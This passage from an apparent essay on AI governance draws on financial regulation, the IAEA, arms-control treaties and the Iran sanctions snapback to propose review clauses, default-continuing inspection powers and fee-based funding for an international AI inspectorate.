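*Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, Romano's companion essay, describes crisis laws as a one-way ratchet. That is hard to reconcile with the 1999 repeal, the 2000 derivatives law or the 2018 rollback. She is right that statutes are slow to change, but in the meantime regulators can relax the detailed rules, stop enforcing them or lose staff. Coffee's account fits the American record better, though Romano's warning about hurried drafting still applies to any law that passes.

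### Review clauses and funding for an AI body

In all three cases, institutions gained powers after a failure: the Additional Protocol after Iraq, peacekeeping after Suez, and capital buffers after Lehman Brothers. They lost support through fading memory and rivalry between states, and an AI body would have to survive both. Fading memory explains much of what happened in finance, where looser rules brought immediate benefits and the last crash seemed distant. The IAEA and the Security Council suffered more from rivalry. Between 2006 and 2026, Russia and China changed their minds about helping the West press Iran, though they had not forgotten the nuclear danger.

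When a treaty has an expiry date, its survival depends on relations between its members when that date arrives. The NPT's members extended it indefinitely in May 1995, when its first 25 years were up. Russia stopped allowing inspections under New START in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor.

The default outcome of a review matters more than the review itself. Under the resolution that endorsed the 2015 deal with Iran, any of the other governments still in the deal could complain of a serious breach. UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could veto that vote, so the veto, which normally blocks sanctions, could be used to bring them back. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September,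 although Russia and China disputed that this was lawful.

An AI agreement could use the same device. Inspection powers and the duty to report incidents would continue after each review unless members voted to end them. Technical limits would expire much sooner. If members could not agree on a new compute threshold, the old one could fall automatically as algorithms improved. This would address Romano's worry about outdated rules without giving companies the opportunity that Coffee fears. The obstacle is getting the United States and China to accept it, since they could no longer protect themselves by refusing to agree.

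An inspectorate's funding needs similar protection. From 1985 the IAEA's members held its regular budget almost constant after inflation for nearly two decades, while its work grew with the collapse of the Soviet Union and the discoveries in Iraq. A fixed charge on large training runs or data centres would make an AI inspectorate's income rise with its workload. Such charges are common in banking, but they can encourage leniency if companies can choose their supervisor. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to a federal agency that was funded by fees from the firms it oversaw and had a reputation for leniency. Congress later abolished that agency. Every company above the threshold should therefore have to pay the same body.

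Legislators can also take guaranteed money away. Dodd-Frank let the new consumer protection agency draw its funds from the Federal Reserve without asking Congress each year, but in July 2025 Congress cut the maximum from 12 to 6.5 per cent of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses. An international treaty that fixed the formula for several years would be harder to change, though a large member could still refuse to pay. Ireland's experience suggests that even a well-funded inspectorate can be timid. An AI body could publish each year how many inspections it carried out, how many serious faults it found and how long companies took to correct them, so that outsiders could see its supervision weakening before an accident.
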